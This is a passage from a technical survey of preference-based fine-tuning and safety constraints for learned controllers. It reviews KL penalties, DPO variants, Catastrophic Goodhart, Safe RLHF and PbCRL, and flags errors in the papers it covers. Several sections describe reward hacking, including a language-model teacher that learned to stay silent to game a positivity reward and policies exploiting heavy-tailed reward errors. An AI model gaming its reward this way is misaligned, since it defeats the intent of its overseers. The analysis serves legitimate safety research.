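|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, stay out of the zone | 0% to 100% of runs (see below) | 98% | 90% |
| Stacking, centres close | Final offset from 3.9 to 0.9 cm | 88% | 92% |
| Stacking, blocks aligned | Final misalignment from 33° to 21° | 88% | 96% |

The Push-T figures almost certainly give the percentage of runs that avoid the undesirable zone, although the paper's text describes them as the percentage that enter it. The text's description would mean that fine-tuning sent every run into the zone. That conflicts with the rest of the paper, where the learned reward penalises the zone, the plotted paths move away from it, and the average run grows from 58 to 120 steps because the tool takes a detour.

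The detour also explains the lower success rate in Push-T, where the new preference conflicts with the task. In stacking, the preference helps with the task, because a block placed centrally and squarely is less likely to fall.

Chen and colleagues also varied the KL weight. In Push-T, a large weight kept the policy close to where it started. A small weight let the policy follow the learned reward but caused a large drop in success, because that reward did not cover pushing the block to the target. The effect in stacking was less regular. An engineer therefore has to find the right weight by trial, which is easier in a simulator than on a plant.

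The paper's equations contain a second error. They add the KL term, with a non-negative weight, to an objective that the policy maximises, which would reward the policy for moving away from the reference. The plus sign must be a misprint, because larger weights kept the policy closer to the reference in the experiments. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) uses a minus sign for the same kind of term.

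FDPP combines reward learning with a KL penalty and was tested only in simulation. Its forbidden zone resembles a safety limit, but the method treats the zone as a preference and does not prevent the tool from entering it. The reward model was trained only on states that the original policy visited, and it gave values near zero everywhere else.

### Two directions of KL divergence

The KL divergence is not symmetric. The penalty used so far is the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is large when the policy often takes actions that the reference policy rarely takes. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, is large when the policy rarely takes actions that the reference policy often takes.

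*On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) summarises the usual view that, when the policy is too simple to match its target, reverse KL often concentrates on one peak while forward KL typically covers them all. In the obstacle example, a single Gaussian fitted with reverse KL would settle on the left or right route, while one fitted with forward KL would stretch across both routes and the obstacle between them. A diffusion policy is flexible enough to avoid this problem.

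The two penalties also lead to different solutions when the policy can represent anything. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for a single decision under forward KL:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\lambda - \hat r(a)},$$

where $\lambda$ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the feed valve with $\beta = 1$, this raises high feed from 1% to 47%, compared with 6% under reverse KL. The same $\beta$ does not enforce the same closeness in both cases, but the example shows a real difference. Forward KL weights each action by how often the reference policy takes it, so it pays little attention to the rare ones. It can even permit an action that the reference policy never takes, which reverse KL rules out. For an engineer who worries about unusual actions, reverse KL looks like the better choice in principle.

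Experiments on language models have also tended to favour reverse KL, for reasons unrelated to safety. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that reverse KL worked better for mathematical reasoning, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices too varied. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), forward KL made learning steadier but gave a lower final score, although the penalty tied the policy to a recent version of itself rather than to a fixed reference. The main evidence for forward KL in robotics comes from a method that uses no reward model.

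### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a reward model first. *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises the derivation. The closed form above already expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \beta\log Z$. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, in which $\log Z$ cancels. If people preferred action $a_w$ to $a_l$, the loss for that pair is

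$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l)}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred action and halved that of the other. With $\beta = 1$, the policy implies an 80% chance that a person prefers the first action. With $\beta = 0.1$, it implies only a 53% chance, so the loss keeps pushing the policy further from the reference.

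DPO can train on stored recordings, so it does not require trial and error on the machine. But it does not produce a separate reward model that engineers could inspect or use to score new behaviour.

Applying it to a controller requires an extra assumption. The term $Z$ depends on the state, so it cancels only if both actions start from the same state, but people usually compare whole runs, which soon pass through different states. Vatsa and colleagues assume that each step of the preferred run is probably better than the step at the same time in the other run. A bad valve setting in a preferred run therefore counts as good.

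Their method, RoDiF, adds up the log-ratios over the denoising steps and allows for wrong labels by letting the policy disagree with a chosen fraction of the labels. In a simulated task where an arm had to pass obstacles, the original policy took the preferred side in 20% of runs. Fine-tuning raised this to 88%, or 84% when the researchers reversed 30% of the labels. They chose the fraction knowing how many labels were wrong, which a user would have to guess. Results on other tasks were weaker. In block sorting, for example, use of the preferred order rose only from 23% to 38%. The choice of $\beta$ again mattered, since the policy kept to its old route at $\beta = 1$, and at very small values it moved less smoothly and collided.

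Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024) make the case for forward KL in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*. They noticed that the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected runs. The policy can widen that gap by making both runs less likely, as long as the rejected one becomes unlikely faster, and the lost probability goes to behaviour that isn't in the recordings. Their version adds a term that keeps the policy imitating the original recordings, which amounts to a forward KL penalty.

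They tested it on three simulated arm tasks and three simulated walking and running tasks, with a program supplying the preferences. The forward version improved the starting policy on all six, by 15% to 75%. The reverse version improved it on the three arm tasks but made it 34% to 89% worse on the others. With no penalty, the policy got worse on every task. This is good evidence that continued imitation stabilises DPO. It does not contradict the feed valve example, because that example concerns the ideal solution of each objective, while the experiment compared approximate losses, and training on those may end far from the ideal solution.

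Results for plain DPO on real hardware are mixed. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) had two robot arms fold trousers, sleeves and T-shirts, each in three styles. For each style, they used 60 demonstrations of the wanted fold, 60 of an unwanted one, and a reference policy that had learned the third style. They compared the methods with ordinary imitation of the wanted fold across a total of 1,170 runs.

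Plain DPO beat imitation in only five of the nine cases, and its average score was slightly lower (0.55 against 0.56, where 1 is a complete fold), although the paper describes the preference methods as consistently better. The researchers' own variant, RKO, beat imitation in all nine and averaged 0.69. RKO labels each demonstration as good or bad instead of pairing demonstrations, and gives more weight to good and bad examples that look alike. The ranking of the better methods is uncertain because each case had ten runs and scores varied widely.

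Other work has extended DPO to larger models and other machines. *NORA-1.5* (2025) applied it to a vision-language-action model, using program-generated preferences, and improved on supervised training in simulated benchmarks. The section on process plants describes a bioreactor experiment that also uses DPO.

### Anchors built from human corrections

A person who takes over a robot's controls demonstrates an action they consider better in that state, which provides more information than a comparison does. With enough of these corrections, an engineer can fit a model of what the person would do and keep the policy close to it. This approach has produced the strongest hardware evidence for fine-tuning near a reference policy. The reward in these experiments measures task progress or completion, so the experiments do not test reward learning from comparisons.

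Human corrections vary in quality. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that operators acted consistently when picking up an object but inconsistently when a step required precision. Their method, SiLRI, fits a Gaussian to the human actions in each state and lets the policy deviate further where the Gaussian is wider. For Gaussian policies, keeping the average action within a suitable multiple of this spread is enough to bound the KL divergence. The paper's theorem states the converse, which does not follow with the constant it gives, but the method relies only on the direction stated here. A separate network sets the weight on imitation, raising it in states where the policy deviates more than allowed and lowering it elsewhere.

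The researchers trained policies for eight tasks on two types of robot arm, spending 40 to 65 minutes on each task. SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time that HIL-SERL, a leading earlier method, needed. On the hardest task, hanging a decorative knot on a hook, SiLRI succeeded in all 15 test runs. Pure imitation of the corrections succeeded in about half, and two other reinforcement learning methods never succeeded. When someone moved the knot just before the robot grasped it, SiLRI's success rate fell to 53%. In a test on another task, a robot trained with a fixed imitation weight learned as quickly at first but got worse as poorer corrections accumulated, which supports varying the weight by state.

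Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, go further and vary the tolerance by action dimension, such as each joint of the arm. A vision-language-action model proposes an action, and its weights stay fixed. A small added policy adjusts the proposal. From past corrections, another network predicts the action $\hat a$ that a person would substitute, and how much people vary in each dimension, $\sigma_i$. Training then aims to satisfy

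$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions, and adds a charge for moving away from the original proposal. In a phone-charging task, the spread of the corrections differed about threefold between joints. The same deviation therefore counted about nine times as much in the most consistent joint as in the least consistent one.

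The researchers compared BEE with two methods that also leave the large model unchanged. RLT keeps the policy near the model's proposals and uses corrections, but without this weighting. DSRL adjusts the random noise from which the model generates actions and does not use corrections. All three had the same amount of robot time.

| Task | Original model | RLT | DSRL | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging (critical phase) | 90% | 58% | 93% | 100% |
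| Snack hanging (full task) | 0% | 22% | 13% | 85% |
| Cloth aligning (critical phase) | 37% | 73% | 32% | 90% |
| Bowl placing (simulated, full task) | 28% | 77% | 30% | 90% |
| Average | 38.8% | 57.5% | 42.1% | 91.2% |

The averages include a simulated task, but they are similar for the three real tasks alone, at 92% for BEE, 51% for RLT and 46% for DSRL. In two of the real tasks, however, the figures cover only the final, delicate phase. RLT has no public code, so Zhao, Yan and colleagues had to rebuild it, and their version reached 97% on phone charging with about three times the data. The snack task gives the clearest support for their idea, since success fell sharply when they replaced the separate tolerances with a single one per state.

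These anchors help a robot learn quickly, but they are a poor substitute for a safety limit. They are loosest where people are inconsistent, which in SiLRI's experiments included the steps that needed the most precision. They also apply only during training, and BEE's correction model no longer runs once training ends. Even during training, the policy sometimes violates them. In BEE's phone-charging run, the share of violations settled well above zero. For physical protection during training, Zhao, Jin and colleagues instead confined the robot's hand to a fixed box no more than 38 cm along any side.

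## How much safety the KL penalty provides

A KL penalty ensures that violations stay rare only if it keeps the fine-tuned policy extremely close to a reference policy that almost never breaks a limit. A KL divergence that looks small still allows a rare violation to become hundreds of times more frequent.

### A bound on violations

Suppose the reference policy violates a limit in a share $p$ of episodes and the new policy does so in a share $q$. Let $D$ be the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole episodes. Now sort the episodes into those with a violation and those without, and ignore all other differences. Ignoring information cannot increase a KL divergence, a fact known as the data-processing inequality, which *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) applies to the same kind of two-way split. The divergence between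 the two groups is therefore at most $D$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le D .$$

The table solves this for a reference policy that violates the limit once in 10,000 episodes ($p = 0.0001$).

| KL divergence per episode (nats) | Per step, over 1,000 steps | Largest possible share of violating episodes | Compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.4% | about 40 times |
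| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 2.3% | about 230 times |
| 1 | 0.001 | 16% | about 1,600 times |
| 9.2 | 0.0092 | 100% | 10,000 times |

A safer reference policy helps only a little, because $p$ enters only through a logarithm. With one nat of divergence, making the reference 100 times safer lowers the largest possible share from 16% to just under 10%.

The second column matters because the divergences of individual steps add up. Both policies run on the same machine, so the probabilities of its disturbances cancel, and the divergence per episode is the expected sum of the per-step divergences between the policies' action distributions in the states the new policy visits. For Gaussian policies of equal width, a divergence of 0.001 nats per step corresponds to moving the average action by only 4.5% of a standard deviation. At that rate, a robot that chooses 50 actions a second reaches one nat in 20 seconds,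 or 1,000 steps. A ten-hour batch in the stirred tank, with one valve setting a minute, would reach 0.6 nats, which allows violations in about 10% of batches.

The sum grows even faster if the algorithm measures each update against the previous version of the policy instead of the original reference. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Gaussian whose mean moves by the same amount in the same direction at every update. After $K$ updates, its divergence from the starting point is $K^2$ times that of a single update, so ten updates of 0.01 nats each produce a total divergence of one nat.

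Control engineers face a similar problem when they plan with an uncertain model of the disturbances. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Hu and Hong showed in 2013 that a chance constraint which must hold for every distribution within a given KL divergence is equivalent to an ordinary chance constraint with a rescaled confidence level. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (2024) calls the rescaled level a perturbed risk level. The same calculation shows how safe a reference policy would have to be. To guarantee at most one violation in 10,000 episodes after fine-tuning:

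- with $D = 0.0001$, the reference must be about six times safer than that;
- with $D = 0.001$, it may violate the limit in fewer than two episodes in a billion;
- with $D = 0.1$, it may violate the limit in about one episode in $10^{439}$.

No test could establish either of the last two. Even showing with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 episodes without a violation.

### What is possible and what is typical

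These shares are worst cases. A policy reaches them only by making every violating episode more likely by the same factor, which random disturbances may prevent. Training would also have to favour violations.

Suppose the learned reward mistakenly gives violating episodes a total of $R$ more than other episodes, and treat the choice of an episode as a single decision. Fine-tuning then multiplies the odds of a violation by $e^{R/\beta}$, according to the closed-form solution for the KL penalty. If $R$ equals $\beta$, the share of violating episodes rises only from 0.01% to 0.027%. *SAGE* (2026) proves a general version of this for language models, showing that the best policy under a KL penalty stays near the reference when the reward comes only at the end and few reference episodes earn any. Reaching 16% would take an error of about $7.5\,\beta$, which is large for a single judgement but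 only $0.0075\,\beta$ a step over 1,000 steps. If the reward model correctly scores violations as bad, the same formula makes them rarer than under the reference policy.

The bound also applies only under the conditions in which the engineer measured $D$ and $p$. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes this point about language models trained with a protective instruction in the prompt. A small divergence during that training does not bound unsafe replies when the instruction is absent. Similarly, a divergence measured in a simulator does not bound what a robot does with a workpiece that was not in the simulator.

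### Actions the reference policy never takes

The exception is a reference policy with exactly zero probability of violating the limit. Any policy with a finite KL divergence from it also has zero probability of a violation, because the term $q\ln(q/p)$ is infinite for $p = 0$ and any positive $q$. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, consider this a reason to prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any event. A total variation limit of 0.01 would allow a violation in 1% of episodes even if the reference policy never caused one.

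A KL penalty can rule out an unsafe action only if the reference policy gives that action zero probability, and most learned controllers do not. A Gaussian policy gives every action some probability, as does a diffusion policy whose last step adds Gaussian noise. A deterministic controller gives zero probability to every action except the one it chooses, so any change to it makes the KL divergence infinite. Adding noise makes the divergence finite, but it also gives unsafe actions some probability. Engineers therefore have to exclude unsafe actions from the reference policy explicitly, which requires knowing which actions are unsafe in each state.

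A restriction does not prevent unsafe contact if it still allows the actions that cause it, as a real-robot experiment by Lu and colleagues shows. They left a vision-language-action model unchanged and trained a small network to choose the random noise from which it generates actions. In an early attempt at a bead-placing task, they limited each noise value to between −5 and 5, but the model could still generate any action that noise in this range produces, and the arm made unintended contact with the table. Some noise values had moved close to the limit during training, and the networks that estimated future reward disagreed about six times as much on newly proposed noise as on noise the robot had already used. This run had no KL penalty, so it does not test one. Lu and colleagues point out that none of their bounds on divergence limits collisions, forces or joint angles.

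### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The penalty is also meant to limit the harm from errors in the learned reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that it can fail completely at this when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high learned reward and a KL divergence close to zero, but are no more useful than the reference policy.

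When rewards have a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average reward with little KL divergence from the reference policy by making rare, extreme rewards more likely. Suppose that, under the reference policy, the probability of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A new policy raises this probability to $10/t$ by making all rewards above $t$ more likely by the same factor, which adds about 15 to the average reward. The KL divergence shrinks as $t$ grows, from 0.15 nats at $t = 1{,}000$ to 0.0024 nats at $t = 100{,}000$. If the reference probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, which is a light tail, the divergence would be close to 10 nats in both cases.

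Kwa and colleagues extended this result from single distributions to policies that make a series of decisions, assuming that each action leads to one definite next state and that the total reward depends only on the final state. Both assumptions fit a language model that writes a reply and receives one score. The extension does not apply directly to a physical machine, which is subject to disturbances and usually accumulates reward throughout an episode. The result for single distributions is more general and also applies to quantities other than reward. If the damage per episode is heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence does not limit the expected damage.

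This failure may be uncommon. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. The language reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed. In one case, a policy that output their best adversarial text 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The failure also cannot occur with a bounded reward, such as Robometer's progress score, which runs from 0 to 1. However, clipping the reward does not stop a policy from preferring a dangerous state that the reward model scores slightly too high. Kwa and colleagues also show that usefulness can keep growing as the penalty weakens if the errors are light-tailed, but this result requires the errors to be independent of true usefulness, which they think is unlikely in practice.

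### References that only imitate a trusted policy

So far, $p$ has referred to the reference policy itself. In robotics, people usually trust the human demonstrators, and the reference policy is a network that imitates them. Cohen and colleagues showed that staying close to the imitator does not ensure staying close to the demonstrator.

Suppose operators never open a valve during feeding, but the imitator opens it 0.5% of the time. Imitation training barely penalises this, since the divergence of the operators from the imitator is only 0.005 nats. A fine-tuned policy can then open the valve as often as the imitator does with zero divergence from the imitator, although its divergence from the operators is infinite.

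Their main theorem concerns unfamiliar situations. It assumes an ideal imitator that assigns some probability to every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour, and more to explanations that can be written as short programs. One such explanation is that the demonstrator behaves normally until the first snowfall and then does whatever earns the most reward. Recordings without snow cannot rule this out, so the imitator gives it some probability, and a fine-tuned policy can adopt it for a one-time KL penalty. That penalty depends on the length of the extra code needed to describe the change in behaviour, and does not increase with the number of recordings. More recordings help only by making the simplest event missing from them more complicated, which happens extremely slowly.

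No real network is such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with a language model, Mixtral. Their agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. It had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because the student's empty reply then received a safe, neutral score. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, the reference model also predicted silence, so staying silent added little divergence. A second language model rated the original teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% with the 20-nat agent. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that practitioners should count the total divergence rather than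 the average per token.

This advice applies directly to controllers, which often take thousands of steps in an episode. The theorem serves only as a warning, because a neural imitator may behave differently from the ideal one in a new state. It may assign high probability to a bad action, and the penalty would then keep the new policy close to that action. Demonstrations usually contain few examples of a machine near its limits, so engineers have the least reason to trust the imitator there.

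Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of a request for help. If the set contains the true model, a policy's divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a simple ensemble of networks where mistakes could be catastrophic. An operator could answer a request for help within the minutes that a slow process allows, but not within the 20 milliseconds between a robot's actions.

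### Replacing KL with Rényi divergence

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, respond to the heavy-tail problem by replacing KL with Rényi divergence of some order $\alpha > 1$:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right)^{\alpha} .$$

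As $\alpha$ approaches 1, $D_\alpha$ becomes the KL divergence. Higher values of $\alpha$ penalize a policy much more for making a rare action common. The best policy under a limit on $D_\alpha$ multiplies the reference probability by a power of the amount by which the reward exceeds some threshold, whereas the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies it by an exponential of the reward.

Rényi divergence also gives a stricter bound on violations. If $D$ now stands for the Rényi divergence per episode, then

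$$q \le \left(e^{D}p\right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha},$$

which *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves for removing training data from a model. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) proves it for communication channels and includes infinite order, where the bound becomes $q \le e^D p$. With one nat and $p = 0.0001$, the new policy can violate the limit in at most 1.6% of episodes at order 2 and 0.027% at infinite order, compared with 16% for KL. The comparison flatters Rényi divergence somewhat, because it is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies, so one nat of it allows less change.

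Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the expected reward finite for a family of heavy tails that excludes power laws such as the $1/t^3$ above. They also fine-tuned a language model on rewards made heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. As training continued, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. The same pattern appeared when the policy searched for nonsense text that the reward model scored highly. However, they used the same penalty weight throughout, which makes the Rényi penalty stronger as well as different in shape, so a heavier KL penalty might have prevented some of the collapse.

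For many controllers, the KL and Rényi penalties differ only in strength. If both policies draw an action from Gaussians of equal width, the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ for that decision is exactly $\alpha$ times the KL divergence, so switching to it is equivalent to multiplying $\beta$ by $\alpha$. At infinite order, any shift in the mean makes the penalty infinite. Rényi divergence could make more difference for policies that can change the shape of their action distribution, but Zhang and colleagues tested only language models.

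### What the penalty is still good for

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) provides the best evidence from control problems. The researchers trained policies in simulation on plausible but flawed rewards, then measured the true reward. In the insulin task, for example, the flawed reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. The rewards were written by hand, so the experiments test the effect of staying close to a reference policy but not reward learning from comparisons. The table gives the true reward at the best weight for each type of penalty (higher is better).

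| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic response | Insulin dosing (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The KL penalty prevented a collapse in all three tasks, but it clearly improved on the reference policy only in the traffic task. In the insulin task, a policy could stay close to the reference's actions by giving only slightly less insulin at each step, yet still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results by using the chi-squared divergence to penalise differences from the reference in how often the policy visited each state and took each action there.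 This method needs another network to estimate the divergence, and it still permits individual violations. They also chose the best penalty weights using the true reward, which an engineer usually cannot measure.

A small KL divergence also limits changes in average cost. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) uses a result from Achiam and colleagues (2017) that bounds the difference in expected cost between two policies by their KL divergence in the states they visit. Pinsker's inequality gives a simple version for whole episodes. If an episode can cost at most $C$ and the KL divergence over whole episodes is $D$, the expected cost rises by at most $C\sqrt{D/2}$. With $D = 0.01$, the rise is at most about 7% of the largest possible cost. If the cost has a known maximum, this bound can help a policy that starts well inside an average-cost budget stay within it.

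## Learning safety limits from feedback and meeting them on average

Keeping a policy close to a reference policy limits its costs only indirectly. An engineer can instead give the learning algorithm an explicit limit on the average cost. If nobody can write the cost as a formula, the engineer can learn it from human feedback, much like a reward.

### Reward under a budget

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, the cost $c_t$, to the usual states, actions, dynamics and reward. The best policy earns the most reward among those that meet the average-cost constraint with budget $\kappa$. The usual way to find it is with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price for each unit of cost. The policy learns to maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. After each round of episodes, the algorithm adjusts the price with a step size $\eta$:

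$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{average cost} - \kappa)\big).$$

Suppose the stirred tank is allowed to average one minute above 90 °C per batch but currently averages three, and the step size is $\eta = 0.1$. The penalty per minute then rises by 0.2 with each update. Once it reaches 2, the policy gains from an extra minute above 90 °C only if that minute brings more than two units of reward. If the average drops below one minute, the penalty falls and the policy can take more risk again.

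This saves the engineer from guessing a fixed penalty weight. However, the policy tends to use up its whole budget, because the penalty weight falls when the policy stays under budget. The weight also rises only after the policy has exceeded the budget, so the method offers no protection while the policy is learning. SafeVLA, covered under robots and vehicles, applies the same approach to a vision-language-action model.

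### Safe RLHF: one model for reward, another for cost

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combined this method with human feedback for language models. Refusing to answer a dangerous question is harmless but unhelpful, so anyone giving a single overall preference has to weigh harmlessness against helpfulness. Crowdworkers therefore ranked pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each reply as safe or unsafe, and could call it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

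The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. They then fine-tuned the language model with a Lagrange multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the full objective, which also includes a KL penalty. After three rounds, human evaluators found the model more helpful and less harmful than the starting model.

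Dai and colleagues originally wrote a hard constraint that every possible reply had to satisfy. They replaced it with a constraint on the average because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee the stricter version. Most later methods also constrain the average.

Their cost model gives safe replies a negative cost and unsafe ones a positive cost, which makes the average even more permissive. Nine replies with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, so they satisfy a limit of zero. Very safe behaviour can therefore offset harmful behaviour. A cost that counts minutes above 90 °C is never negative, so a batch can offset overheating in other batches by at most its unused share of the budget.

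### Why a limit needs more than comparisons

As with rewards, comparisons leave a constant in the learned cost undetermined, so they cannot establish where a safety limit lies. Dai and colleagues added in the 2024 conference version of their paper that ordinary preference models do not capture thresholds well. People therefore also need to judge separately whether each episode is acceptable.

The Bradley-Terry model can treat such a label as a comparison with an imaginary episode exactly at the limit. Let the learned cost of that episode be zero. A person who calls a real episode safe prefers it to the imaginary one. If the real episode has a learned cost of $\hat C$, the model gives this answer the probability

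$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\hat C}} .$$

A learned cost of −2 means an 88% chance that the person calls the episode safe, and a cost of 2 means a 12% chance. The engineer adds the cross-entropy loss for these labels to the loss for the comparisons. Nobody needs to record the imaginary episode or state the budget as a number. If operators accept batches with up to one minute above 90 °C, their labels reflect that limit.

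The zero point of the cost scale has to be fixed in advance. Low and Kumar (2025) point out in *TRACES* that a model that learns the cost and the budget separately can add the same constant to both without changing its predictions.

Even perfect labels and comparisons do not determine the average cost. Suppose the true budget is 20, nine episodes cost 10 each, and a tenth costs 150. The average cost is 24, which is over budget. A cost model might give each of the nine a score of −1 and the tenth a score of 3. It would rank every pair correctly and put every episode on the right side of the limit, but the average score would be −0.6, so the learning algorithm would treat the constraint as satisfied.

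### PbCRL: correcting for rare, expensive episodes

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that cost models often underestimate the average cost in control tasks. One failure tends to lead to others. For example, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to hit something again. A few episodes therefore have very high costs, which gives the cost distribution a long right tail. A cost model trained in the standard way tends to produce a more symmetric distribution, so its average is too low.

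PbCRL changes the loss for unsafe episodes. The standard loss uses $\sigma(\hat C)$ as the probability that an episode is unsafe, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\hat C$ is the episode's learned cost. PbCRL uses $\sigma(\hat C-\delta)$ instead, which pushes the learned cost of unsafe episodes beyond a "dead zone" between 0 and $\delta$. With $\delta = 1$ and a learned cost of 1, the gradient pushes an unsafe episode's cost upward with magnitude 0.50, compared with 0.27 under the standard loss.

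Li and colleagues prove that this gives every unsafe episode a higher learned cost, and conclude that the distribution has a heavier tail. The proof treats each episode's cost as a separate number, although in practice one network produces them all. It also shows only that the costs increase, which may not be enough to correct the average. In the ten-episode example, raising the last score from 3 to 4 changes the average from −0.6 to −0.5, which is still negative when it should be positive.

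PbCRL first trains the cost model on stored recordings, then collects a smaller number of labels while the policy learns. It uses the new labels to adjust $\delta$ until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share. This adjustment would not help in the ten-episode example, where both shares are already one in ten. Another term in the loss spreads the cost model's scores for different episodes further apart, to give the policy a stronger learning signal.

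The main tests used six simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. In three of them, a robot had to move forward quickly without exceeding a speed limit. In the other three, Goal, Push and Button, it had to reach a target, push an object or press the right button without hitting obstacles. The table gives the true average cost per episode, with the return (total reward) in brackets. The standard model is an adaptation of Safe RLHF, and RLSF is an earlier method.

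| Task and budget | True cost known | Standard model | PbCRL | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 5 | 4.82 (2,619) | 5.58 (2,494) | 4.66 (2,367) | 3.26 (2,084) |
| Walker2d, 5 | 4.88 (3,057) | 4.91 (2,807) | 4.62 (2,659) | 3.66 (2,415) |
| Humanoid, 5 | 5.03 (5,876) | 5.89 (5,948) | 4.85 (5,247) | 4.05 (4,816) |
| Goal, 20 | 20.70 (23.50) | 26.97 (24.26) | 18.50 (23.41) | 8.20 (5.78) |
| Push, 35 | 36.17 (4.77) | 41.85 (4.09) | 34.86 (3.20) | 20.05 (1.07) |
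| Button, 40 | 38.25 (8.96) | 50.78 (9.01) | 37.51 (8.73) | 4.26 (−2.01) |

PbCRL's average cost was within budget on all six tasks. The standard model exceeded the budget on five, by 35% on Goal. On the sixth, Walker2d, it stayed within budget and had a higher return than PbCRL, so PbCRL's correction was unnecessary there and lowered the return. On Push, PbCRL's return was a third lower than that from training on the true cost.

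These figures are averages over five training runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the budget even when the average did not. On Push, the reported spread between runs was 3.13, which means at least one of the five must have exceeded 35. Even training on the true cost slightly exceeded the budget on three tasks, which shows that the multiplier meets its target only approximately.

The experiments give good evidence that the dead zone matters on Goal. Without it, PbCRL's true cost was 28.05. A dead zone of 0.1 barely helped, but one of 2 lowered the cost to 16.49 with a small loss of return. The later labels also helped, since the cost on Goal was 22.70 with stored recordings alone. Removing the term that spreads out the scores left the final cost almost unchanged but lowered the return from 23.4 to 20.7.

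A model's accuracy in separating safe from unsafe episodes did not reliably indicate whether its policy met the budget. On Button, the standard model classified 82% of episodes correctly and PbCRL 80%, but only the standard model's policy exceeded the budget. That policy's learned cost was −0.51, which was within the limit, so an engineer who checked only the cost model would have missed the violation.

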